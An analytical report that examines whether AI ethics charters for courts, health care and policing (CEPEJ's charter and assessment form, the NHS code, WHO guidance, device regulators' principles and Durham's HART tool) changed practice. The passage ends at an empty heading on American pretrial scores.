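# Did Early AI Ethics Charters for Courts, Health Care and Policing Change How AI Was Used?

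## What did the early charters ask for, and how could anyone tell whether they worked?

AI ethics charters are published lists of principles for building, buying and using artificial intelligence in a particular field. Between 2018 and 2023, public bodies and professional groups issued a series of them for courts, health care and policing. The UK government's *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology* (2018), which announced a code for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), said the service was already using AI to diagnose heart disease and lung cancer earlier and to match patients to clinical trials. Courts and police forces were also adopting AI tools, including software that searches case law and facial recognition.

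In this report, a charter is any published set of principles for AI in one sector or government that people can ignore without penalty, whether it is called a code, guidance, a covenant or guiding principles. A binding rule is a law, regulation or formal directive whose breach can have legal or administrative consequences.

A single document can contain both advice and binding rules. In January 2021 the British government replaced its NHS code with *A guide to good practice for digital and data-driven health technologies* (2021), written for companies that hope to sell to the health service. Much of it is advice, such as having a clear account of the problem a product solves, and a company that ignores this will look like a weak bidder. But manufacturers selling to the NHS must also meet a clinical safety standard called DCB0129, which is binding under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.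 They have to keep a log of hazards, write a safety case before release and get a trained clinician to approve the documents.

### Why write a charter instead of a law?

Some charters come from bodies that cannot make binding rules. One such body is the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), an expert body of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union. Schmidt (2026) explains in *Does soft law matter?* that CEPEJ neither drafts treaties nor monitors whether states obey them. Its six-member working groups write guidelines and studies. Representatives of the member states, mostly from justice ministries, then adopt them unanimously. Lawyers call the results soft law, meaning rules without legal force that courts and governments may still take into account.

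Schmidt, who has a stake in this as secretary of CEPEJ's working group on AI, gives two reasons for wanting soft law even where hard law exists. Legislation often leaves unclear how to comply with it, and guidelines can explain how. Guidelines also come sooner. CEPEJ adopted its AI charter in December 2018, while the EU's AI Act dates from June 2024.

A charter can also be a first offer in a negotiation. The Health Research Authority's *Updated Code of Conduct for the application of data-driven technologies* (2019) describes the NHS code as setting out what the service expects from companies and what they can expect in return. Industry, academics and patient groups helped draw up the principles. Three national regulators of medical devices wanted to agree on a common starting point across borders before anyone wrote formal standards. Britain's police chiefs said they wanted to be open about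 their principles from the outset, while work on applying them continued.

### Five texts

CEPEJ's charter has five principles, which its *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025) restates. Designers must make AI tools compatible with fundamental rights. They must prevent the tools from creating or worsening discrimination between people or groups. For quality and security, they should use certified sources and unaltered data, in a secure environment, with models that people from several disciplines have helped to build. They should make their methods accessible and understandable and allow outside audits. The last principle, "under user control", means that users understand the tool and make their own choices. CEPEJ (2018) explained in a presentation note that a judge should always be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result and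 to depart from it. The note is addressed to private legal technology companies as well as public bodies, lawmakers and the legal professions.

The NHS code appeared in draft in September 2018 and in an updated form on 19 February 2019. Digital Health's *Ten principles of NHS AI code of conduct published* (2019) gives the list. Suppliers should:

1. find out who will use the product, what those people need and in what setting;
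2. state the result they are aiming for and how the product will help to bring it about;
3. use data in line with the guidelines that apply to the purpose;
4. be fair, transparent and accountable about which data they use;
5. use open standards;
6. be open about the limits of the data and the algorithms;
7. show what type of algorithm it is, how they examined the ethics of its data use, how they will validate it and how it will fit into care;
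8. produce evidence of effectiveness and value for money;
9. build security into the design;
10. define the commercial strategy.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on AI for health in June 2021, after work by 21 outside experts in fields such as bioethics, law and computing. Its six principles cover human autonomy; well-being, safety and the public interest; transparency and intelligibility; responsibility and accountability; inclusiveness and equity; and AI that is responsive and sustainable. Some are fairly concrete. According to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021), the transparency principle means that developers should publish or document information before anyone designs or deploys a system. Under the last principle, they should keep assessing a system in actual use.

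The device regulators' text is the most technical. In the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out ten principles on 27 October 2021. Makers of medical devices that learn from data should:

1. draw on several kinds of expertise throughout the product's life;
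2. follow good software engineering and security practice;
3. use study participants and data that represent the intended patients;
4. keep training data independent of test data;
5. base reference data on the best available methods;
6. fit the model's design to the data and the intended use;
7. focus on how well the human and the AI perform together;
8. test under clinically relevant conditions;
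9. give users clear, essential information;
10. monitor the model after release and manage the risks of retraining it.

In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted a version that Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call practically identical. It adds some detail, though, for instance on users who rely too heavily on a device.

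The policing charter came last. All members of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together the heads of Britain's forces, endorsed its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023) on 28 September 2023. The covenant centres on transparency and fairness, and aims for proportionate and responsible use that builds public confidence. Everyone who develops or uses AI in policing "must give due regard" to its principles. That is stronger language than the other four issuers used, but it only obliges a force to consider the principles, not to follow them, and the covenant sets no penalty.

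| Charter | Issuer and date | Addressed to | Principles | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical charter on AI in judicial systems | CEPEJ, December 2018 | Legal technology companies, public bodies, lawmakers, legal professions | 5 | Checklist; outside audits allowed; certification encouraged; self-assessment form from December 2023 |
| Code of conduct for data-driven health and care technology | UK Department of Health and Social Care, September 2018, updated February 2019 | Companies supplying the NHS | 10 | None at launch; approval mark and enforcement planned |
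| Ethics and governance of AI for health | WHO, June 2021 | Governments, developers, companies, civil society, international bodies | 6 | No checking body; considerations for developers, ministries and hospitals |
| Good Machine Learning Practice | US, Canadian and UK device regulators, October 2021 | Device makers, standards bodies, regulators | 10 | None of its own; device law applies separately |
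| Covenant for Using AI in Policing | National Police Chiefs' Council, September 2023 | Developers and users of AI in policing | Agreed set, centred on transparency and fairness | Duty of "due regard", no penalty |

The last column has the least in it. Below, a self-assessment is a check by the body that runs or supplies an AI system, and an independent audit is a check by a body that has no stake in the system but has access to its data, code or results.

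CEPEJ did the most to make its charter checkable. The *European ethical charter on the use of Artificial Intelligence in judicial systems* (2018) had a checklist in an appendix, and its presentation note mentioned audits by outside experts and a renewable certificate, which CEPEJ "encouraged". Five years later CEPEJ added a form with 29 questions for court systems to answer before buying or building an AI tool. One question is whether anyone has clearly defined the problem the tool is meant to solve. Ticking "no" brings up the advice "you should reconsider deploying this AI system". Another is whether the tool could help someone profile judges, and the form lists possible remedies, such as making the data anonymous.

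Oberto (2024), who chairs another of CEPEJ's groups, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities* that the form facilitates outside audits and allows independent verification. This claim seems generous, because no outsider has to see the answers. IT managers, project managers and purchasing officials in the court system fill in the form, or they ask the supplier to do it as part of a bid. CEPEJ recommends that they then discuss the answers in a supervisory group. This self-assessment may still be useful, since a project manager who has to write down the purpose of a tool might notice that the tool lacks a purpose.

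Out-Law's *Code on data-driven health technologies developed in the UK*, a law firm's news report from the launch, describes the NHS code as voluntary for the moment. British ministers intended to enforce its standards later and to create an approval mark that would help NHS buyers identify companies that followed them. Suppliers were already getting a mixed message, because Simon Eccles, then the senior clinician for information technology in English health and care, told Digital Health that the code "sets the bar companies will need to meet" to bring products into the NHS.

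WHO and the device regulators set up no checks. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reissued the WHO text as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), but labelled it informative and placed mandatory provisions outside its scope. The device regulators meant their principles to inform later standards, and IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) still describes them as a "call to action" to standards bodies and regulators.

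Even without an official check, an outsider can test some principles. Anyone who can see the files can check whether training data was kept apart from test data. Other yes-or-no questions are whether a supplier has published what type of algorithm it uses and whether a court has ever let an auditor in. Respect for fundamental rights and protection of human autonomy are much harder to test, because two honest reviewers could disagree about the same tool. The charters with the most testable principles deal with engineering, but the hardest questions about courts and policing mostly call for judgments like those about rights and autonomy.

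### Five levels of change

"Did the charter work?" can mean at least five things, which an invented example can help distinguish. Eastmoor, an invented hospital, uses a risk score, a computed estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate. (In courts, a risk score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a hearing.) The score flags in advance 80 of every 100 white patients who later need intensive care, and 60 of every 100 Black patients who do.

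1. Text adopted. Eastmoor's board votes to follow a charter that includes a principle on equity. The minutes prove it.
2. Organisation changed. The hospital gives a named doctor the job of reviewing every AI tool, and the hours to do it.
3. Purchasing changed. When the contract comes up for renewal, Eastmoor demands detection rates for each ethnic group, and a supplier that cannot produce them loses the bid.
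4. System changed. The winning supplier retrains the score on records from a wider mix of patients. It now flags 75 of every 100 Black patients who go on to need intensive care.
5. Outcomes changed. Nurses act on the extra alerts, and fewer Black patients at Eastmoor reach intensive care too late.

The chain can break at any step. The board may vote for the charter but change nobody's job, the doctor may write reviews that the purchasing office never reads, or the retrained score may work well on a ward but go unused because nurses have learned to silence its alerts. Changes can also happen without the earlier steps, as when a supplier fixes its product for every customer, including hospitals that have never heard of the charter.

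Evidence also gets harder to find further down the list. Anyone can search the web for policies that cite CEPEJ, but finding out whether patients or defendants fared better requires records that hospitals and courts rarely release. This skews what people report as success. Schmidt argues that CEPEJ's guidelines have considerable impact, and for the AI charter the evidence is mostly references to it by a Spanish committee, the French Council of State and professional associations. These references show only that the text was adopted.

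### Would it have happened anyway?

If Eastmoor does reach the last step, the remaining question is attribution, meaning whether the charter caused the change or it would have happened anyway. There are several other possible causes.

Data protection law is the most obvious other explanation for changes in suppliers' behaviour. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, a few months before the first draft of the NHS code. According to the code, being open about riskier algorithms would help suppliers meet the regulation's transparency rules. The 2021 guide added that a company handling patient data will almost certainly have to carry out a full data protection impact assessment. A supplier that began documenting its algorithms in 2019 may therefore have been complying with the regulation rather than following the code.

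Device law also makes it hard to tell whether the regulators' principles worked. Under the British rules described in the 2021 guide, a maker of low-risk medical software could certify its own product, while riskier classes needed an outside audit. Better testing of a risky device after October 2021 could be due entirely to that audit rather than to the principles.

Court cases can change practice too. The European Court of Human Rights decided *Glukhin v. Russia*, a case on facial recognition, on 4 July 2023, twelve weeks before the police chiefs endorsed their Covenant. A British force that tightened its facial recognition policy that autumn could have been responding to either, or to neither. Press scandals and improvements in the technology are other possible explanations for a change. Eastmoor's supplier, for example, might have retrained its score just because more data had become available.

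A hospital that volunteers for an ethics charter probably already cared about ethics, so it would tend to look better than hospitals that didn't sign, even if the charter had no effect.

Researchers have a few imperfect ways to narrow this down. They can compare Eastmoor with a similar hospital that has the same supplier and the same laws but no charter. They can check the order of events. They can ask the people who made the decision, though those people may flatter themselves. They can also look for the charter's wording in contracts and specifications, but this works well only if the wording is distinctive, and the charters are similar. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) cites an analysis of 36 influential sets of AI principles from governments, companies and professional bodies. Fairness appeared in all of them, privacy and accountability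 in 97% and human oversight in 69%. A fairness clause in a hospital contract could therefore have come from many sources other than the hospital's charter.

### Do codes of ethics change what people do?

An experiment avoids the attribution problem because the researcher decides who sees a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing professional society. They repeated the design of an earlier behavioural ethics study with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants read 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions and stated how they would respond. The researchers told some of them to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group.

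They found no difference. In a 2018 NC State press release, Murphy-Hill said that keeping a robust code was admirable and that the open question was what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

This is decent evidence against the simplest account of how charters work, in which a person reads some principles and then decides differently. With 168 people and one reading of the code, the study can't rule out a small effect, and what people say about a made-up scenario is a weak guide to what they do at work under a deadline. More importantly, a charter may not need to persuade any individual developer. At Eastmoor the change comes through the tender, and the supplier's engineers could retrain the score to win the contract even if they didn't care about ethics. McNamara and colleagues did not test that route, and the case for sector charters mostly rests on it.

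In the same experiment, participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it, according to Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research for practitioners. The sample was very small, and nobody assigned the news stories at random, so people who follow such stories may already be more careful. Still, the finding is consistent with the suspicion that bad publicity causes some of the changes credited to charters.

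Surveys reach more people but give weaker evidence about causes. In August and September 2024, Baldwin and colleagues questioned 414 people in 43 countries, 276 of them from a paid online panel and 138 from forums and social media. About three quarters had experience of developing AI. Managers and requirements analysts (who write down what a product must do) were more active than others in building ethics guidelines into development. People in government and in mid-sized companies described stronger ethical arrangements than people in smaller or less structured workplaces.

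Of all the factors in the survey, knowing about government initiatives on AI, above all the EU AI Act, was most strongly correlated with knowing AI ethics principles. This is a correlation between self-reports, and people who read about AI policy will learn about both the initiatives and the principles. But the Act is binding and carries fines, so it probably taught some people the vocabulary of the earlier charters.

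The earlier studies that Baldwin and colleagues review are mostly discouraging. Vakkuri and colleagues found that ethics guidelines had limited impact on developers, who tended to treat AI features like any other software, and that companies neglected ethics when it competed with efficiency and business goals. Pant and colleagues surveyed 100 developers and found that awareness of the principles depended mainly on workplace policy, personal interest and media coverage. Reuel and colleagues observed that companies can look readier for responsible AI in their structures, processes and frameworks than they are in practice. Eastmoor would be an example if it had a reviewing doctor, a committee and a well-written policy, but its score still flagged only 60 patients in 100.

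## What did European courts do with the Council of Europe charter?

A year after adopting its charter, CEPEJ began planning a certificate for court software that met the five principles, but no certificate appeared. Courts instead got the 29-question form, an advisory board and a public register of court tools. In 2024, institutions in four countries tried the form on their own software.

### Why there is no certificate

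The work started in December 2019 with CEPEJ's *Étude de faisabilité préliminaire sur la mise en place éventuelle d'un mécanisme* (2019), the brief for a feasibility study. Matthieu Quiniou, a Paris barrister and university lecturer, wrote the study, which CEPEJ adopted a year later.

The main question in Quiniou's (2020) *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services* was who should do the checking. He thought self-assessment would make software companies more vigilant but would not be enough in a field as sensitive as justice, especially for systems that learn from data. Under his most practical option, the company would assess itself, approved certifiers would check the technical side, and CEPEJ or a partner body would review the effects on human rights. He sketched a department modelled on the one the Council of Europe uses to certify pharmaceutical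 substances. Its inspectors could suspend or withdraw a certificate.

He also turned the principles into tests. To look for discrimination in a search tool, an inspector would repeat one search several times, changing only the surname, home address, income or family situation, and see whether the results changed. To check user control, the inspector would look for a notice telling defendants that AI plays a part in their case, and for a working way to opt out and go before an ordinary court. Two inspectors running these tests would probably agree on the result, but they might well disagree if they had only the principle of respect for fundamental rights.

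A system that keeps learning may stop complying soon after it is certified, so Quiniou wanted continuous monitoring, partly by software that CEPEJ would have to build and maintain. He also favoured a mandatory certificate, because companies with the most advanced algorithms might skip an optional one rather than hand over their source code. CEPEJ can't make certification mandatory, but the European Union can, and the European Commission was already proposing compulsory checks for high-risk AI, including AI in courts.

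According to Justicia's *CEPEJ* (2020), a short news item, the next steps were to consult all member and observer states and to send an action plan in 2021 to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body. CEPEJ had a roadmap for a label ready by June 2021. By then the European Commission had published its draft AI Act, and CEPEJ put off the decision after talks with the Commission. In December CEPEJ (2021) adopted a revised roadmap without the "fully-fledged labelling initiative", citing doubts about whether its own label would add value and be sustainable.

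The decision not to create a second certificate alongside a compulsory one made sense, at least for EU members. But 20 of the 47 states then in the Council of Europe were outside the EU, and the Act's main duties for court systems apply only from December 2027. The revised roadmap also acknowledges that raising awareness of the charter had not proved "sufficient for its actual application".

The new plan had five parts: an assessment tool, a pilot of that tool, an advisory board, a register and training. CEPEJ still allowed for a label that a program could earn after a thorough assessment with published documentation. CEPEJ (2024) listed the five parts again in the advisory board's terms of reference, but the list no longer included the label.

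CEPEJ created the board at its June 2022 meeting in Malta. It has five experts on two-year terms, who meet up to four times a year and receive travel expenses but no pay. They follow the spread of AI in courts, run the register and advise CEPEJ. The board has no power over any court or supplier, whereas Quiniou's inspectors could have withdrawn a certificate.

### How the form works

CEPEJ adopted the form, officially the Assessment Tool, in December 2023. Quiniou wrote it with Alexandra Tsvetkova, another member of the board. Officials can use the form for ideas when they write the specifications for an AI tool, complete it before they buy or build the tool, and use it again when they update the tool.

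Four opening questions deal with who built the system, where it will work and what it is for. The other 25 follow the charter's principles. Nine of the 29 questions can bring up CEPEJ's advice to reconsider deploying the system. The answers that trigger it include:

- a tool with no defined purpose or setting;
- a tool meant to take decisions that can't give legal grounds for them;
- a bias whose cause nobody can find, or which nobody has tried to reduce;
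- unofficial training data whose use the court can neither justify nor avoid;
- no safeguards for the integrity or the secure storage of data;
- source code or training data that nobody can audit, if this threatens a fair trial.

Some answers that seem just as serious lead to no follow-up question or advice. Question 12 covers tools that play a part in decisions to deprive people of liberty, but the official has to describe a tool's calibration only if the tool encourages release over imprisonment. The questions on bias are also less strict than they look. An official who admits that nobody has audited the system for bias is advised only to "consider" an audit, and an official who reports an audit can name the company offering the system as the auditor.

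The advice to reconsider has no automatic effect, so a project manager can read it and still sign the contract. CEPEJ describes it as a way to tell the person filling in the form how important the point is. The form has no step for publishing the answers or sending them to CEPEJ, and nobody has to convene the supervisory group.

A court could give the form more force by using it in a tender. Suppose it attaches the form to a call for bids for transcription software. Each bidder's legal representatives complete it, and one of them ticks that the source code is not auditable. The court can reject that bid, negotiate for access or accept the risk. CEPEJ also allows the court to treat the completed form as an "accountability requirement for the provider". If the answers became part of the contract, a supplier that had given false ones would presumably be in breach, and the charter, which is not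 itself enforceable, would have some force through contract law. All of this depends on the court choosing to use the form, which it has no duty to do.

### Four courts try the form

In May 2024 the advisory board took on the job of preparing a pilot, according to CEPEJ's *Assessing the potential impact of artificial intelligence systems on human rights* (2024). The self-assessments began that September, and CEPEJ held meetings to help participants with their answers. Quiniou reported the results in *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* (2025). He had written the certification study, co-written the form and joined the board, so he was reporting on his own work.

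| Country | System | Built by | Check for bias | Bias reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | GIADA 2, which assigns criminal cases | Outside supplier, to the court's specifications | Audits by the court's own team and by third parties | None |
| Spain | Speech-to-text for hearings | Justice ministry, from the openly licensed models Whisper and Pyannote | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Estonia | Salme, which transcribes hearings | Outside supplier, to the court's specifications | No audit | Trouble with some dialects |
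| France | Pseudonymisation of court rulings | The Cour de cassation, from the French model CamemBERT | Audits of code, model and data | Foreign place names missed more often |

Participants had no difficulty with the form but asked for clearer wording in two questions. They told Quiniou that it usefully complemented checks they had already made and could later serve as a standard tool. All four also said that some questions did not suit systems as low-risk as theirs.

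CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the advisory board, acknowledges that CEPEJ designed the form mainly for high-risk AI but tried it on low-risk tools so that somebody could use it for the first time. This was a sensible way to find confusing questions, but it can't show whether the form would stop a bad decision-support tool. All four systems were also already in place or being introduced, so nobody tested the form at the stage it is meant for, when a court can still reject a system.

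The Estonian answers show that a bad answer on the form may lead to little action. Nobody had audited Salme, or the outside model it builds on, for bias. The respondent still identified a likely bias, because the training data had too few speakers of some dialects. Salme could therefore transcribe testimony in those dialects less accurately. The developers reduced the problem with richer data. In such cases, the form recommends considering an audit before deployment, but Quiniou does not report that one followed.

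### Who fixed the French tool?

The best evidence of a change to a system comes from France, where courts must publish their rulings as open data. The Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, expects to receive 3 to 5 million rulings a year once the programme is complete. Its software finds and replaces personal details in each ruling before publication.

The software caught foreign place names less reliably than French ones. A published ruling might therefore hide that one party lived in a village near Lyon but reveal that the other lived in one near Porto, making the second party easier to identify. Staff changed the model to rely less on what an address looks like and more on the structure of the document, presumably including where a place name appears in it. The court's innovation lab also wrote an algorithm that points human annotators to passages where the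 model is less reliable.

The correction probably came from the court's existing process. Quiniou writes that the participants had already audited their systems, in varying depth, before the pilot. He attributes the correction to the court's annotators, engineers and magistrates, and notes that the form's questions overlapped with those the teams building the tool were already asking. The court also had its own reason to act, since the tool's purpose was to hide addresses.

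The charter might still have influenced the teams earlier. It had been public since 2018, and the court has close links with CEPEJ. One of the court's advocates general now sits on CEPEJ's bureau. The teams' questions could have resembled the form's because both came from the charter, but any competent team building such a tool would check which addresses it misses. A date for the correction or an internal document citing the charter would help to settle the matter, but Quiniou gives neither.

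The pilot documented the bias in a published report, so developers of the register's 26 tools for anonymising or pseudonymising documents can now check for the same fault.

CEPEJ revised the form in June 2025, two weeks after the date on the pilot report. Quiniou had proposed ending question 21, on whether outsiders can audit the source code, with a separate question about trade secrets. The revised form mentions trade secrets only in brackets. His larger suggestions were to add questions for low-risk systems and perhaps to divide the form more clearly by risk or type of use. The new version still has 29 questions. Four apply only to certain kinds of tool, but otherwise a court with transcription software gets the same form as one with software that proposes criminal sentences.

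### The register

The register is the most visible product of the roadmap. Radu, who built it as CEPEJ's expert, describes the work in *Best practices in promoting the use of AI applications* (2026). The register opened on 5 April 2023 with 47 tools and grew in batches to 65, 92 and, by December 2023, 100. CEPEJ's *1st AIAB Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the total at 125 at the end of 2024. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) put it at 176, of which 146 are in Council of Europe member states. The figure of 92 that Oberto gave in October 2024 was probably a 2023 count.

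These numbers are a poor measure of how many courts use AI. The advisory board complained that national contacts tend to classify almost any new software as AI, and the register also includes other legal technology. In 2024 the board removed tools that only private firms use, but planned and pilot systems, once excluded, can now appear. Some countries report the modules of one large system separately. Germany and Spain supply 66 of the 176 entries. The register also leaves out some tools. Radu had identified 238 and excluded 62, mostly because information was incomplete, and CEPEJ's *Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and AI*, the register's own page, warns that some projects exist only in a single court.

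The entries would be more useful if they recorded whether anyone had assessed each tool against the charter. The 2021 roadmap suggested adding evaluations and certificates, and in January 2025 the advisory board expected to add risk categories and references to impact assessments. According to the 2026 report, an entry contains the tool's name, a short description, the year, the status, the country and the intended users. A defendant can learn from an entry that a court has a tool, but not whether anyone checked it.

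Of the 51 tools that the board added in 2025, 33 are classed as decision support, compared with 41 of the 125 tools a year earlier. The category covers software that summarises files, extracts facts from applications or calculates scales for sentences and compensation, as well as risk scores such as the one Catalan prisons use. StruKI, a German project, helps to process applications for legal aid. Decision support may be a secondary function for some of the 33, because the category counts for 2025 add up to 102, exactly two for each tool. The pilot left out this kind of tool, and the board links its growth to large language models that help with research and drafting.

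Officials also have no occasion to fill in the 29-question form when a judge uses a public chatbot, because the judge hasn't bought or built anything. The 2026 report calls this unauthorised use "shadow AI" and treats it as a risk to security and ethics.

### Is justice any better for it?

The board's 2026 report found that countries have no systematic way to collect and analyse data on what these tools do, so nobody knows their effects. It adds that AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but that there is no evidence so far of fairer justice or more accurate decisions. It also found that people often pursue technology for its own sake, with no clearly defined problem to solve, which the form's third question is meant to catch. Two and a half years after CEPEJ adopted the form, either few courts were using it or it was not changing their minds.

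CEPEJ has had a plan to measure effects since 2024, and it already compares courts on two figures. The clearance rate is the number of cases resolved in a year, divided by the number that came in, times 100. Disposition time is the number of cases pending at the end of the year, divided by the number resolved, times 365. A court that starts the year with 350 pending cases, receives 1,000 and resolves 900 ends with 450 pending, a clearance rate of 90% and a disposition time of 183 days. If new software helps it resolve 1,000 instead, the figures become 100% and 128 days. But both figures measure speed, so they would improve just as much if a tool hurried judges into worse decisions.

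Oberto sets out three methods that CEPEJ's group on court delays considered:

1. look for correlations between AI use and efficiency across countries;
2. compare a pilot court that uses a tool with a court that doesn't, or compare rival tools in different pilot courts;
3. add questions about efficiency to the pilot of the form.

The second comes closest to showing whether a tool caused a change. The group chose to start with the third and, at the same time, to look for correlations in its existing country data. Quiniou's pilot report contains no efficiency results.

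A thematic report on AI and digitalisation in the courts is due in 2027. CEPEJ's *46th plenary meeting* (2026), a summary of decisions from June, calls the register an "operational follow-up" to the charter but acknowledges that keeping it up to date takes work. Members supported the idea of an Observatory on AI in Justice that would combine the register, the board and CEPEJ's network of national contacts. They also suggested writing to member states to explain the financial support it might need.

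### Did the charter shape later law?

There may be a better case that the charter influenced law. The advisory board claims that the charter's principles are "fully reflected" in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty adopted in May 2024 that binds the countries that ratify it. This influence is plausible because some people sit on both CEPEJ and the committee that deals with AI for the whole Council of Europe.

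"Fully" is too strong, though. The treaty's principles, as Oberto lists them, include non-discrimination, transparency and oversight, and reliability, which match parts of the charter well. But the list omits two of the charter's more distinctive demands, using certified legal sources and building models with people from several disciplines. Nearly every set of AI principles includes the parts that do match. Quiniou himself noted in 2020 that the principles of UNESCO, the OECD, Malta and Denmark were broadly in line with the charter's. The treaty would probably have included non-discrimination and transparency even without the charter.

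The EU also influenced CEPEJ. The Commission's draft AI Act led CEPEJ to give up its label. The introduction to CEPEJ's form describes tools that help judges with "applying the law to a concrete set of facts", a phrase the AI Act also uses for high-risk court AI. The Commission had published its draft before CEPEJ decided, in 2022, to write the form. The clearest trace of the charter in binding law is in Brazil, where the National Council of Justice cited it in the preamble to its 2020 rules on AI in courts.

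In Europe's courts, the charter clearly reached the first of the five levels of change, adoption of a text. At the second level, the changes were mostly to CEPEJ's own organisation. Appointing a Human Rights Protection Officer to oversee a court's AI, which Question 20 of the form covers, would be a real change inside a court, but Quiniou's summaries of the four pilots mention no such appointment. The pilot included no tender, so it provides no evidence that purchasing changed. The French and Estonian corrections changed systems, but probably for reasons that had little to do with the charter.

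## Were risk scores used by courts, prisons and police audited or redesigned?

The Council of Europe's pilot left out risk scores, the court software that affects defendants most directly. Police forces, prisons and probation services were using these scores before most of the charters existed, so there is a longer record to examine. Several scores were checked in some way, and a few changed as a result. Others are no longer used, though their owners mostly gave cost or doubtful benefit as the reason.

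### From records to a category

In an invented example, a court uses a score to estimate the chance that police will arrest a defendant again within two years. A statistician calculated the weights from old cases. The score starts at −2, adds 0.4 for each earlier arrest and 0.8 if the defendant is under 25. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total, z, into a probability.

A 23-year-old with two earlier arrests scores −2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = −0.4, which converts to a probability of 40%. The court labels anything below 20% low risk and anything from 50% upwards high risk, so this defendant is medium risk. One more arrest would raise the score to 0 and the probability to 50%, which would change the label to high risk. The weights come from the old cases, but somebody chose the cut-offs, and a busy judge may look only at the label.

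Validation means scoring people whose records weren't used to build the score, then comparing the scores with what those people go on to do. If police rearrest about 40 of every 100 people who scored 40%, the score is well calibrated at that level. A validator would also check how often the score ranks people who go on to offend above people who don't.

A bias check repeats these comparisons group by group. Suppose the court compares two districts:

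| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high risk | 400 | 200 |
| High risk and rearrested | 240 (60% of 400) | 120 (60% of 200) |
| Not high risk, but rearrested | 120 (20% of 600) | 160 (20% of 800) |
| Never rearrested | 640 | 720 |
| Never rearrested, but labelled high risk | 160 (25% of 640) | 80 (11% of 720) |

In both districts, 60% of people labeled high-risk are rearrested, so the label means the same thing in each. But people who aren't rearrested are more than twice as likely to have been labeled high-risk in District A. When rearrest rates differ, as they do here (36% against 28%), an imperfect score whose labels mean the same thing in both districts can't also wrongly label people high-risk at the same rate in both and wrongly label people low-risk at the same rate in both. An agency that says it checked for bias should therefore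 say which test it used.

The records are a problem too, because an arrest is not the same as a crime. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of British criminal justice tools, describes a score that probation officers in England and Wales include in their reports to courts. The score predicts only reoffending that the authorities know about and can prove. If police patrol one district more heavily than others, a score could look accurate when checked against such records even though it partly predicts where police patrol.

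### Durham's HART and the ALGO-CARE checklist

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, began developing the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Cambridge academics in 2012 and installed it in 2016. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* reports that the tool used 34 categories of data, including age, gender, offending history and postcode. HART was trained on 104,000 custody histories and classed people under arrest as at low, moderate or high risk of offending in the next two years.

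The label mattered because Durham offered people at moderate risk a four-month programme called Checkpoint, and anyone who completed it avoided prosecution. People labelled high-risk were not eligible.

The early checks were self-assessments. Blue Line Jobs' *Police staff manager wins award for work on risk assessment tool* reports that the head of the force's own criminal justice department helped to validate HART. The academic paper *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* discussed the results of the first validation and proposed ALGO-CARE, a checklist for forces considering such tools. The letters stand for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Under "advisory", for example, a force asks whether an officer still makes the decision. The paper also argued that police might lawfully try unproven algorithms if the trials were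 controlled and time-limited.

No one can penalise a police force for ignoring the ALGO-CARE charter. Its effect on the HART model is hard to isolate because it grew out of HART. Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge researcher behind HART, co-wrote the ALGO-CARE paper and later oversaw a comparison of HART with custody officers.

Durham police altered HART amid concerns that it could discriminate against people from poorer areas, according to the press article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. A 2017 study of the tool had already described how postcodes might create a feedback loop, in which police concentrate on high-risk areas, make more arrests there, and feed those arrests into the next version of the model.

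Fair Trials, a campaign group that wants to ban such tools, reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* that the force used HART on 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, some more than once, and that 3,292 of the assessments came out as high risk. The group also criticizes the force for buying postcode profiles from the data company Experian, with categories such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope".

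HART chose among three categories and was right 53.8% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Fair Trials is therefore unfair to say that HART's accuracy is no better than flipping a coin. A better test is whether HART was more accurate than always guessing the most common category, but we can't tell that from the 53.8% figure alone.

Durham stopped using HART in 2021. The force said it took too many resources to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal standards of oversight. If that was the full reason, principles had an effect, because the force gave up the tool rather than keep spending resources on compliance. But the explanation covers both ethical and legal oversight, and only the ethical part was optional. The police chiefs' Covenant came two years later, so it can't have influenced the decision. Durham has not released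 figures on how many people it prosecuted or sent to Checkpoint after a HART assessment, so nobody outside the force can say how the tool affected them.

### American pretrial scores

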